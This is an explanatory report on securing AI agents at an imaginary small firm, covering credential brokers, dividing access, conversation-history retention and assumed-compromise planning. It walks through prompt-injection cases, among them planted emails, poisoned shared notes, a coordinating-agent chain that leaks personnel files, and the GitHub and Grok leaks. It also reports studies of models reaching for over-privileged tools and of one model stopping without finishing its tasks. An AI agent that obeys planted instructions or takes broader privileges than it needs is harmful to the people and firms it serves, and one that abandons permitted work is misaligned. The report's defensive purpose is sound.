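Short-lived credentials can therefore be less protective than they sound. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads performance data, queries a database, opens support tickets and sends chat messages. Hartman argues that an attacker who compromises the agent while it holds a 60-second token for the performance data can't move on to the other three services, because those credentials don't exist yet. This is true of an attacker who copies the token and leaves, but one who is still directing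 the agent can have it request the other three credentials, as it does in its normal work.

Seven hours of access through a broker is still better for the firm than seven hours with copied keys. With a broker, but not with copied keys, the attacker can do only what the rules allow, the broker logs every request, and switching off the assistant stops new requests.

### The broker as a target

A broker puts all the credentials in one place again, which is what made the agent attractive to attackers. Hartman acknowledges this and calls the part that holds the credentials the highest-value target in the design.

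Hartman's main example of the danger is a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, seven months before the attack that began with LiteLLM's leaked master key. Attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM's published packages, and Hartman gives an estimate of about 500,000 affected corporate identities. Hartman presents this as a reason to adopt brokers, but a broker built from public packages could be compromised in the same way. LiteLLM's software already does much of what a broker does, since it holds keys for many AI providers and forwards requests to them.

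But a broker should be much easier to defend than an agent. The assistant has to read emails from strangers, whereas the broker's policy check reads a few fixed fields, such as the service, the action and the amount, and contains no language model that an email could manipulate. The text of an email does pass through the broker when it forwards a reply from the mail service, but the broker isn't designed to act on that text. A bug in how it processes the data could still let an attacker compromise it.

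The broker also accepts only a few kinds of request, and it doesn't need to browse the web, install extensions or run code written by a model. Its core can be short enough for a person to check line by line. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built an experimental broker in about 160 lines of Python, although one that had to work with many real services would be longer.

Dantuluri and Sundi tried 11 kinds of attack on their broker's design, such as altering a token to widen its permissions, and all of them failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens in another test. A random token has almost no chance of carrying a valid signature, so this test mainly confirms that the broker checks signatures. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the program it belonged to. Dantuluri and Sundi assumed throughout that nobody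 had compromised the broker itself. They work for a company that sells a related product.

Compromising the service that handles credentials for agents could do more damage than compromising an agent. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, a single secret signs every token, so a thief who copied that secret could create valid tokens for any agent. At the imaginary firm, the thief could get all six original credentials. Ganesan points out that secrets in vaults and behind proxies are still bearer tokens, so they would work from anywhere until the firm revoked them. To limit the loss, Hartman's draft erases each credential from memory after use and keeps the log on a separate system. A brief intrusion might then expose only the credentials in use at the time, but an intruder with lasting control could presumably request the rest from the vault.

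By the earlier calculation, a broker holding the firm's six credentials, worth $2,000 each, would hold $12,000 worth. A $5,000 attack on it would be unprofitable if the chance of success were below 42%, which a well-kept broker should manage easily. If a company ran one broker for 1,000 such firms, the credentials would be worth $12 million, and the chance would have to be below 0.04%. Drift also held many customers' credentials in one place, and its stolen tokens exposed hundreds of companies. A specialist company may well protect its broker better than a twelve-person firm could, but it would have to be far better.

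The firm's own small broker would be safest on a separate machine that does nothing else, out of reach of an infostealer on the office computer. The firm would also have to replace all six credentials when it moves them to the broker, because copies of the old ones in the configuration file, backups and traces would still work. Hartman also recommends blocking the agent's direct connections to the services, so that a compromised agent cannot use a leftover key to bypass the broker.

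Under Hartman's rules, the broker issues no credentials if its policy check, its vault or its log is unavailable. That is the secure choice, but a fault would cut the assistant off from all six accounts. Someone at the firm might then keep a spare copy of the keys on the office computer, where malware could find it.

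## How should an agent's access be divided?

The imaginary firm's broker enforces the rules the firm writes, so the firm still has to decide what the assistant may do. If the rules allow everything that any of the twelve staff might want, an attacker who takes over the assistant can do all of it. Segmentation means dividing systems, identities and data so that access to one part does not give access to the rest.

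### Five ways to divide access

| Dividing line | A move it stops | A move it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A planted email makes the assistant open personnel files while it is moving a meeting | The same email makes it cancel the meeting |
| User or customer | A junior employee asks for a summary of files that only the owner may open | A thief who has the owner's login asks for the same summary |
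| Read and write rights | An attacker alters customer records or deletes code | An attacker copies them |
| Running environment | A tampered tool reads another tool's credentials from the disk | The tampered tool sends the other tool an ordinary-looking request |
| Network destination | Malware sends the customer list to the attacker's server | The assistant emails the list to the attacker through the firm's own mail service |

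Dividing access by task can greatly reduce what a coding agent is able to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older kind of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could make such an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this.

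Dividing an agent's access in only one way is rarely enough. Drift had separate tokens for each customer and Cursor's bucket of traces was read-only, but neither measure contained the theft.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025, says that in any one session an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It reads text from people the owner doesn't trust.
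- It can see sensitive data.
- It can change things or send information out.

An agent that can read text from strangers, access private data and send data out can follow a stranger's instruction to leak that data, even if each permission looks reasonable by itself.

### Separate containers in Agyn

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform for running agents that uses most of these dividing lines. When an employee sends a message, the platform does the following:

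1. It starts a copy of the agent for that employee and that conversation only.
2. It runs the agent in one container, an isolated space with its own files and processes, and each tool server in another.
3. It puts each secret only in the container that needs it. This is usually a tool's container and never the agent's.
4. It gives the agent a digital certificate that proves its identity. A gateway passes this identity along with every request, so each internal service knows which agent is asking. The network refuses any connection that the rules don't explicitly allow.
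5. After five idle minutes, it stops the copy and deletes its network identity.

An attacker who hijacks the model finds no secrets in the agent's container. A tampered tool can read its own secret, but not the files of the agent or other tools.

As with a broker, the attacker can still use the tools' credentials without copying them. The agent's working files also survive the shutdown, and the platform reattaches them when the employee writes again, so a file an attacker planted on Monday could influence the agent on Tuesday.

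Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes Agyn. Their only evaluation is a table comparing seven features across Agyn and four rival platforms, and only Agyn has all seven. They did not attack the system, so they base their conclusion that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials only on the design. They also list unfinished work, including hard spending limits and wider coverage of the permission rules.

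### How much excess access is there?

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite three figures to show that excess access is common, but none of the figures measures how much excess access deployed AI agents have.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that identities, meaning the accounts of people or programs, used 1% of their permissions. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments of customers' cloud systems. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days, so if the 1% is a simple average over all identities, the active ones used more than 2.5% on average. Some unused permissions are also necessary, such as the right to restore a backup. Microsoft was promoting a product that finds unused permissions, but the gap is so wide that identities probably do have far more permissions than they use. Microsoft's *2024 State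 of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives a similar figure of 2%.

A GitHub workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that only 900 of 447,238 workflows set their own permissions. The other 99.8% kept GitHub's default, which let them change the repository, and the researchers counted all of those as over-privileged. This percentage reflects how seldom people change the default, not how many workflows needed write access, and the sample came from repositories where automated workflows had already been making changes.

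A platform can change its defaults more easily than its users' habits. GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations in February 2023 but left existing ones as they were (GitHub, 2023). Among the 18,938 workflows that Huang and Lin compared in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, the share with no permissions set fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

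**In simulations of AI agents, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.** In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, and the researchers counted a violation if the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

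The rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Models turned to powerful tools mostly because ordinary ones had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it turned to one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Real tools also fail, but not on every first call, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use. Newer models may also do better.

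Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, and it raised one small model's rate from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this problem reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%, which is still high. The firm would do better to withhold a powerful tool than to trust the model not to choose it.

### Elastic least privilege

Withholding tools is difficult because an agent's needs change from one task to the next. Under Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's proposal, an agent starts with a small amount of access and borrows more when it needs it. The owner limits what it can borrow, and the organisation forbids certain combinations, such as all three properties in the Rule of Two. Each loan has a time limit and uses points from a budget that slowly refills. The service that grants access shows the model how many points each loan uses, and takes the access back when the loan expires, the model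 returns it or the budget runs out.

In their example, the right to read has a weight of 1, the right to write 3 and the right to administer 9. The price per minute is:

price = total weight of borrowed access ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug in a public repository. The session already has one of the three forbidden properties, because the agent reads issues that strangers post. Borrowing read access to the code therefore uses 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 points a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so borrowing read and write access together uses 4 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 points a minute.

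An agent that reads for six minutes and then requests write access for six more uses 93 points, including extra points for making a second request. Requesting read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 points.

In a second example, a planted instruction makes the agent borrow one private repository after another. It gets eight before the next would exceed its budget, and after about 18 minutes the budget runs out and it loses them all. That is too slow to protect the data, because an attacker needs only seconds to copy a repository. The protection comes from the ban on the forbidden combination, which stops the agent from publishing anything after it has read both strangers' text and private code. The ban lasts for the whole session, even after the agent has returned the access.

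These examples come from a short simulation with parameters that the researchers picked to show how the mechanism behaves, so they are not evidence that it works in practice. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, then tested one part of the idea: whether models choose better when they can see how powerful each tool is. They reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest effect:

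| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer low privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved early use of powerful tools but mostly delayed their use rather than preventing it. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then turned to a powerful tool, although any of the ordinary ones would have worked on a second try. Control labels about response time didn't reduce early use on any model, so the content of the privilege labels mattered.

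Even with both the labels and the instruction, this model used an unnecessarily powerful tool in almost 40% of the scenarios. The test also did not enforce any restrictions, so it provides no evidence about the loans, the budget or the forbidden combinations.

### Three agents instead of one

The imaginary firm could replace its assistant with three agents. Each would run in its own environment and have its own identity and rules at the broker.

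| Agent | What it can do | What it can't do | What a compromise exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Read the shared mailbox, draft replies, propose meeting times | Send anything to an outsider without a person's approval | The firm's mail and everyone's appointments |
| Records agent | Read the customer database and the files that the person asking may open; refund up to $100 to the card that paid | Read mail or browse the web | Customer details, those files and some small refunds |
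| Code agent | Read the source code and propose changes | Approve its own changes | The source code, and any harmful change that a reviewer misses |

The Rule of Two explains most of these limits. The mail agent reads strangers' text and private mail, so a person has to approve what it sends, including calendar invitations. The records agent sees private data and can pay refunds, so it must not read strangers' text.

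If each account is worth $2,000 and an attack has a 50% chance of success, as in the attacker's earlier calculation, a $5,000 attack on the single assistant brings in $6,000 on average. The same attack on the mail, records or code agent brings in $2,000, $3,000 or $1,000 respectively, which is less than it costs. Dividing access won't deter planted emails, which cost almost nothing to send, but it limits what each email can achieve.

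### How the parts join up again

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps of a system of agents. One shows who has given authority to whom, and the other shows where information comes from and where it can go. The three-agent design divides authority among the agents, but ordinary conveniences can reopen paths for information to move between them.

An attacker who controls the mail agent could still use password-reset emails sent to the shared mailbox to get into the customer database and file storage. The firm should move account recovery to an address that no agent reads. The records agent can also encounter strangers' text without reading the mailbox, for example if an employee saves Mrs Okoro's attachment in file storage and the agent later opens it.

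Suppose all three agents share the same notes. A planted email could make the mail agent save a note that the owner has approved a $90 refund for a certain customer. The next day, the records agent reads the note and pays the refund. Private details can also leak if the records agent saves them in the notes and the mail agent later puts them in a draft. Giving each agent its own notes prevents both problems.

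**A coordinating agent.** The staff may not want to remember which agent does what, so the firm adds a fourth agent to take requests and pass them on. An attack could then go like this:

1. A stranger's email asks for the personnel files.
2. The mail agent includes the request in its summary of the owner's morning mail.
3. The coordinator treats it as part of the job and asks the records agent for the files.
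4. The records agent supplies them, because the owner is allowed to open them.
5. The coordinator passes them to the mail agent, which attaches them to a draft reply.
6. The owner, who has twenty drafts to approve, clicks "send".

Every agent stayed within its permissions. The coordinator would be safer if it could pass only fixed fields between agents, such as an invoice number and an amount. In their elastic proposal, Parkinson and colleagues make an agent and its helpers share one budget and one record of what they have read, so the whole group would count as exposed once the mail agent had read a stranger's email. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this record cannot track data passed to an unrelated agent.

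### The costs, and the case for broad access

Divided access blocks some legitimate work. If Mrs Okoro emails to ask for a refund, the old assistant could read her message, check the order and pay her. With divided access, an employee has to carry the request from the mail agent to the records agent. Under the elastic proposal, a programmer whose session includes strangers' text would need the owner to grant an exception before moving private code into a public repository.

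A model's caution can also leave tasks unfinished. When it had no extra information in Parkinson and colleagues' test of labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

Approvals take time and may not get much attention. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, but people who approve nearly everything are presumably not reading closely. If one in five of the firm's 240 daily conversations needed a 30-second approval, the staff would spend 24 minutes a day on approvals. Grouping requests could help. In the simulated theft of private repositories, the owner received one request covering 22 repositories, which is quicker to read and more obviously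 suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

Somebody also has to update the rules when staff leave, tools change or a temporary exception is no longer needed. In Microsoft's 2024 report, the number of different cloud permissions had grown by 22% in a year, to 51,000. A twelve-person firm may have nobody with the time or knowledge to keep its rules up to date. People are also tempted to switch off rules that are too strict.

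More access often makes an agent more useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent's purpose is whatever its user asks next. An agent summarising one software issue may find that the issue depends on another and usefully summarise both, which a rule allowing only the first would prevent. Users also value not having to spell out a whole task at the start. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the choice of permissions as an unsolved trade-off.

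An agent that can move freely between strangers' emails and the customer database is useful to a sales manager, but the same access makes it useful to an attacker. The Rule of Two offers a compromise by allowing an agent very broad access if it gives up one of the three properties. For example, a firm could let an agent search every file and customer record if the agent reads nothing from strangers and cannot send anything out.

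## How much conversation history should be kept, and who should be able to read it?

An agent with broad access to customer files can also have broad access to old conversations. The imaginary firm has kept a year of them, mainly because nobody decided to delete any.

### How much a time limit removes

The basic calculation is:

records exposed = messages per day × days kept

Someone who sends an assistant 40 messages a day leaves 40 × 730 = 29,200 messages in two years. If the firm deletes messages after 30 days, a thief finds only 40 × 30 = 1,200, which is 96% fewer. At the rates that Zaman and Garimella found in donated ChatGPT histories, those messages would include:

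| | Kept for two years | Kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 29,200 | 1,200 |
| Messages with personal information | About 10,100 | About 410 |
| Messages about physical health or a diagnosis | About 390 | About 16 |
| Messages about account credentials | About 190 | About 8 |

Volunteers disclosed information at a fairly even rate, with 52% of the disclosures in the first half of an average history, so deleting old messages removes roughly the same share of disclosures as of messages. It removes a smaller share of the distinct facts, because people repeat themselves. For example, someone who has infusions every Tuesday will probably mention them in any given month, including the months that are kept.

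Deleting old conversations also deletes the keys in them. The firm's staff have about 60,000 conversations with the assistant in a year and about 5,000 in 30 days. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a live key, keeping them for 30 days instead of a year cuts the expected number of live keys from six to 0.5, and the chance of at least one from 99.8% to 39%. A 30-day limit would also have deleted most of the traces in Cursor's bucket long before the attacker opened it.

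These figures assume the thief copies the store once and leaves. A thief who goes unnoticed for 60 days also gets each new day's messages, for a total of 3,600 under a 30-day limit. The limit also has to cover every copy. Qi and colleagues list retention limits and access control among the things agent memory needs, since a note about someone's illness can outlast the conversation it came from.

### What 30 days of messages still reveal

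In Zaman and Garimella's study, the first 5% of a user's history already contained most of the signal about gender and country. The 1.24 million messages came from 1,057 users and from the tenth of donors with the shortest histories, whom the researchers dropped. The remaining users therefore averaged between 1,060 and 1,175 messages each, and 5% of that is 53 to 59 messages, or about a day and a half of use at 40 messages a day. The typical figure was probably lower, because a few heavy users raise the average and the researchers filtered out some messages before the model saw them.

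| Share of history the model read | Average number of messages | Days at 40 a day | Country right | Gender right | Age bracket right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 55 | 1.4 | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | About 280 | 7 | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 100% | About 1,100 | 28 | 81% | 76% | 52% |

A 30-day store of 1,200 messages is therefore about as long as the average volunteer's entire history. Deleting the other 28,000 messages would still leave a thief with roughly as much text as the model had when its guesses were most accurate. Even a one-day limit would make little difference to guesses about gender, which were never much more accurate than always guessing "man".

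Deleting conversation history sooner helps most against harms that depend on a particular old message, such as one containing a forgotten password, a confession from last winter or details of a debt since repaid. It hardly limits what an attacker can infer about someone's lasting traits. It also does little to prevent payment fraud, because the fraudster needs a recent invoice, or the theft of business plans, which are most valuable before they are announced.

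### Redaction before and after saving

The firm could also keep messages but remove the secrets from them. Software can do this before saving each message or by scanning stored messages later.

| | Redaction before saving | Scanning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the software can consider | Usually one message | Whole conversations |
| How long a recognised secret stays in the store | It never enters | Until the next scan |
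| What it misses | Secrets that look like ordinary text | Copies that have already left the store |
| If it mistakes ordinary text for a secret | The text is gone for good | A person can check before deleting it |

When the bookkeeper pastes in the courier's API key, software can recognise the key's opening characters and save a placeholder instead. But if the assistant asks for a password and he replies "marmalade", a filter that looks at one message at a time has no basis for removing the word. A later scan can read the question and answer together, and can use detection patterns written after the message arrived. By then, though, the monitoring service and the model provider may have copies, and a thief may already have stolen the password. The scanner also has to read all the stored messages, which makes it another target for attackers.

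Using both methods helps only if they miss different keys. Suppose each catches 90% of keys, and a year's records would otherwise contain six live keys. The first method misses 0.6 of them on average, and the second reduces that to 0.06 if its misses are unrelated to the first's. If both rely on the same list of patterns, the second finds nothing new and 0.6 remain. Whenever a scan finds a key, someone needs to revoke it.

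### Conversations without names

Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because the remaining details can still identify one person. Suppose a city has 200,000 adults, one in 500 plays in a brass band, and one in 200 has regular hospital infusions. Then 400 people play in a brass band and, if the two traits are unrelated, only about two of them also have infusions. A third detail, such as working for a firm that is about to close its Leeds shop, would probably leave one person.

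Checking each message separately misses what the messages reveal together. Zaman and Garimella used the same model to filter users' messages and then to infer the users' traits from those that remained. The model had passed each remaining message individually, but it could still infer a good deal from all of them together.

People are not much better at spotting what their words imply. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts from which a model could infer something about the writer, such as income or place of birth. The participants did little better than chance at predicting what it could infer. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, which worked in 28% of cases. Their rewrites did better than a specialised redaction tool's but worse than ChatGPT's. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the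 least effective. Making the text vaguer, for example by changing "my infusion" to "an appointment", worked better. The 28% figure may be too pessimistic for everyday messages, because the texts were synthetic and chosen because they gave something away. It may also be too optimistic for ordinary redaction, because the participants were told which fact to hide.

### Encryption and the compromised agent

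Some operators don't encrypt conversations at all. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three unencrypted databases, with no password, belonging to Sears Home Services, an American repair business. They held 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. Some of the recordings kept capturing household noise after the call ended.

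An operator can better protect conversation history by encrypting each user's or customer's history with a separate key. A thief who copies the database then also needs the keys, and one stolen key opens only one history. Deleting a user's key makes every encrypted copy of that history unreadable, including those in backups. But the agent's program needs access to the keys to work, so an attacker who controls the program can also get them or have it decrypt the text. The damage is smaller if each copy of the agent can obtain only the key of the person it is working for.

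If users hold the encryption keys, the operator can't read stored conversations while the users are away. This protects against a breach at the operator, a curious employee and, to some extent, a court order. However, users who lose their key also lose their history, and they must leave a key with any agent that works overnight. Once a user unlocks the history, a compromised agent can read whatever the user can.

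Confidential computing protects text while a program is using it by running the program in a part of the computer's memory that the machine's owner can't read. The hardware can also sign a statement of which program is running, called remote attestation, so that a user's device releases its key only to that program. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are a problem because each new version is a different program that somebody has to check.

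Confidential computing does not protect against prompt injection. The hardware can confirm that the right program is running, but an agent can follow a planted instruction without any change to its program.

| Protection | Against someone who copies the database | Against the operator's staff | Against someone who controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each user or customer | Strong, if the keys are elsewhere | Weak, if staff can fetch the keys | Limits the theft to histories the agent can unlock |
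| Keys held by the user | Strong | Strong while the user is away | None once the user unlocks the history |
| Confidential computing | None unless the stored data is also encrypted | Strong, if it works as designed | None |

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the security company used planted text to make Grok, xAI's assistant, disclose a user's past chats. Encrypting the chats on disk would not have helped, because Grok was allowed to read them.

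A better protection is to let the agent search only part of the history the firm keeps. The firm could store two years of conversations but let the agent search only the current user's last 30 days. The user would need a separate sign-in to open an archive of older conversations. A hijacked agent could then reach 1,200 of that person's messages instead of 29,200.

### Reasons to keep records

Users often want their history kept. The sales manager may need to know what he agreed with Mrs Okoro last spring, and the assistant gives better answers if it can look that up. Companies also use conversations to train models, as Cursor did.

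Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each may look like an ordinary failed attempt. Records also help when the customer is the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

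Investigators need records that go back far enough to show how attackers got in. The attackers who took Drift's tokens in August 2025 had been in Salesloft's GitHub account since March, so a 30-day log would not have covered their entry. The law can also require a company to keep evidence even if its own policy is to delete it.

### What the large providers keep

Retention rules for personal accounts differ mostly in their exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the rules for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives those for Claude. Google gives the default for its Gemini assistant, and Google (2025) describes what happens to chats that human reviewers have read. Terms.Law, a legal website, reported in September 2026 that Google's three-year rule still applied.

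| Assistant | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons, or if OpenAI has already separated the chat from the account |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training, up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
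| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Deleted, except for reviewed chats | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read, separated from the account |

Several of these exceptions rely on separating a chat from its owner's account. That makes the owner harder to find, but a thief who steals the chat could still try to identify them from details in it, such as the fact that they play the euphonium. At OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't delete files the user has saved separately from it. Anthropic keeps the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, which is longer than it keeps the chats.

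Providers usually keep conversations for a shorter time when a business uses their API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its rules. OpenAI has a similar limit. A provider with such a limit would hold about a month of the firm's conversations, while the office computer holds a year of them, so the firm can reduce the stored history more by changing its own settings than by choosing another provider.

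Some customers negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider stores nothing after answering a request. As Notion learned from Fireworks, a customer may be unable to verify this until something goes wrong.

### When a court overrides deletion

In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would normally have deleted. The newspaper wanted them preserved as potential evidence, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. The order did not cover the Enterprise or Edu versions, or API customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not store.

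OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) notes that logs already saved under the order remained accessible for the case. In October, OpenAI wrote that it was still storing some data from April to September, under the control of a small legal and security team. A person who sent 40 messages a day and immediately deleted them could have had about 7,000 messages in storage by the end of September, compared with at most 1,200 without the order.

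In July 2026, The New York Times and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. This is only an accusation, but it shows why a company's lawyers may prefer to keep too much conversation history.

Stored conversations can also pass to a new owner. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general asked a bankruptcy judge to settle privacy concerns before the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, could sell its data. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that the attorneys general were also worried about minors. Users had agreed to share their conversations with one company, and a buyer might use those conversations very differently.

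### Monitoring without handing over the conversations

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Its staff can't read them by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It has published a technical white paper on the threats and controls, so customers can examine the design, but they still have to trust that it works as described. During those 30 days, the stored conversations are also a potential target for anyone who breaks into Anthropic's systems.

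Many regulated businesses found even this hard to accept. OpenAI responded with a different design, Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share the text. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of the rollout to 22 September.

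Anthropic announced a similar option on 1 September. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to the customer's staff. The rollout was due to begin in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

In both designs, somebody still keeps a record. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that zero retention shifts investigation to the customer. A large bank has staff for that work and probably guards its cloud account well. The imaginary firm has neither the staff nor a well-guarded account, so it might be safer leaving the record with the provider. Review by the customer's staff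 also works badly if one of them is responsible for the misuse.

### A short full record and a longer reduced log

The firm could keep complete conversations for 30 days and a much smaller log for a year. For each action, the log would record the time, person, agent, account, type of action and amount of data returned, and whether the broker approved the action. It would leave out messages, search terms and results. Qi and colleagues also recommend keeping logs for accountability while removing personal information from them.

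| What the firm keeps | What a thief could read, per person | What investigators could learn about an intrusion five months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for two years | 29,200 messages | Anything that the agent recorded |
| Everything for 30 days | 1,200 messages | Nothing |
| Everything for 30 days and a reduced log for a year | 1,200 messages and a year's list of actions | Which accounts the agent used, when and for whom |
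| Nothing | Only what passes through while the thief is there | Nothing |

If an attacker copied the customer database in June, the reduced log would show an unusually large result on the day of the theft, and the firm would know which customers to warn. The log couldn't show which email had contained the planted instruction. It is also still sensitive, because a year of calendar changes every Tuesday morning suggests something about the person who made them.

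The firm could make up for some of the lost detail by keeping suspicious conversations longer. If it flagged 1% of messages and kept those for two years, a thief would find about 1,480 messages per person, 95% fewer than 29,200. But a filter for suspicious text also catches innocent conversations about drugs, violence or despair, so the extra 280 messages could be among the most damaging if stolen.

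Access to the 30-day record should depend on the reader's job. Employees need access to their own conversations, and the assistant needs access to the current user's recent ones. The person who maintains the office computer needs to back up the encrypted files but not to read them. If the owner has to investigate something, a second person could approve opening particular conversations, with each opening logged. These limits matter even in a firm of twelve who trust each other, because colleagues would recognise the woman with the infusions at once, while a stranger would need the concert programme to identify her.

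## How do you plan for an agent that is already compromised?

The imaginary firm's logs would help after a theft only if somebody noticed the theft and knew what to do next. Assumed-compromise planning means designing systems and rehearsing responses on the assumption that an attacker will get in or already has.

The assumption that an agent is already compromised comes from zero-trust security. A zero-trust system checks every request and grants as little access as it can, whereas older company networks checked people at the edge and largely trusted whatever was inside. The usual definition, in Special Publication 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), refers to "a network viewed as compromised". The *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* from the US National Security Agency (NSA) add that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened.

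Anyone who is attacked often can reasonably assume that an agent is already compromised. If a company has a 98% chance of stopping each attack and faces 58 in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁸, or 69%. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but it failed to stop one more.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November, calling the three engineers involved A, B and C.

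Engineer A maintained the systems behind Binance's wallets, which store its cryptocurrency. In June, A clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced A's computer and credentials. But the attackers now knew A's job and who else worked on the wallets.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine job site in September. A supposed HR representative interviewed B first and shared a social media account with personal photos to build trust. Near the end of a second interview, the attackers told B to download a coding assignment, which B downloaded on a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software missed.

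On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of A and Engineer C, who also worked on the wallets. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a blog post on the findings, notes that Binance did not explain how the tool helped the attackers. According to Muncaster, they found a deployment token on A's computer that let its holder start new programs in Binance's systems.

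Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, that it suspected the laptop of a DevOps engineer. A was a DevOps engineer, and Binance had rotated A's credentials in June. If that rotation was complete, Binance must have issued the token afterwards, so A still had powerful access on a laptop despite the new keys.

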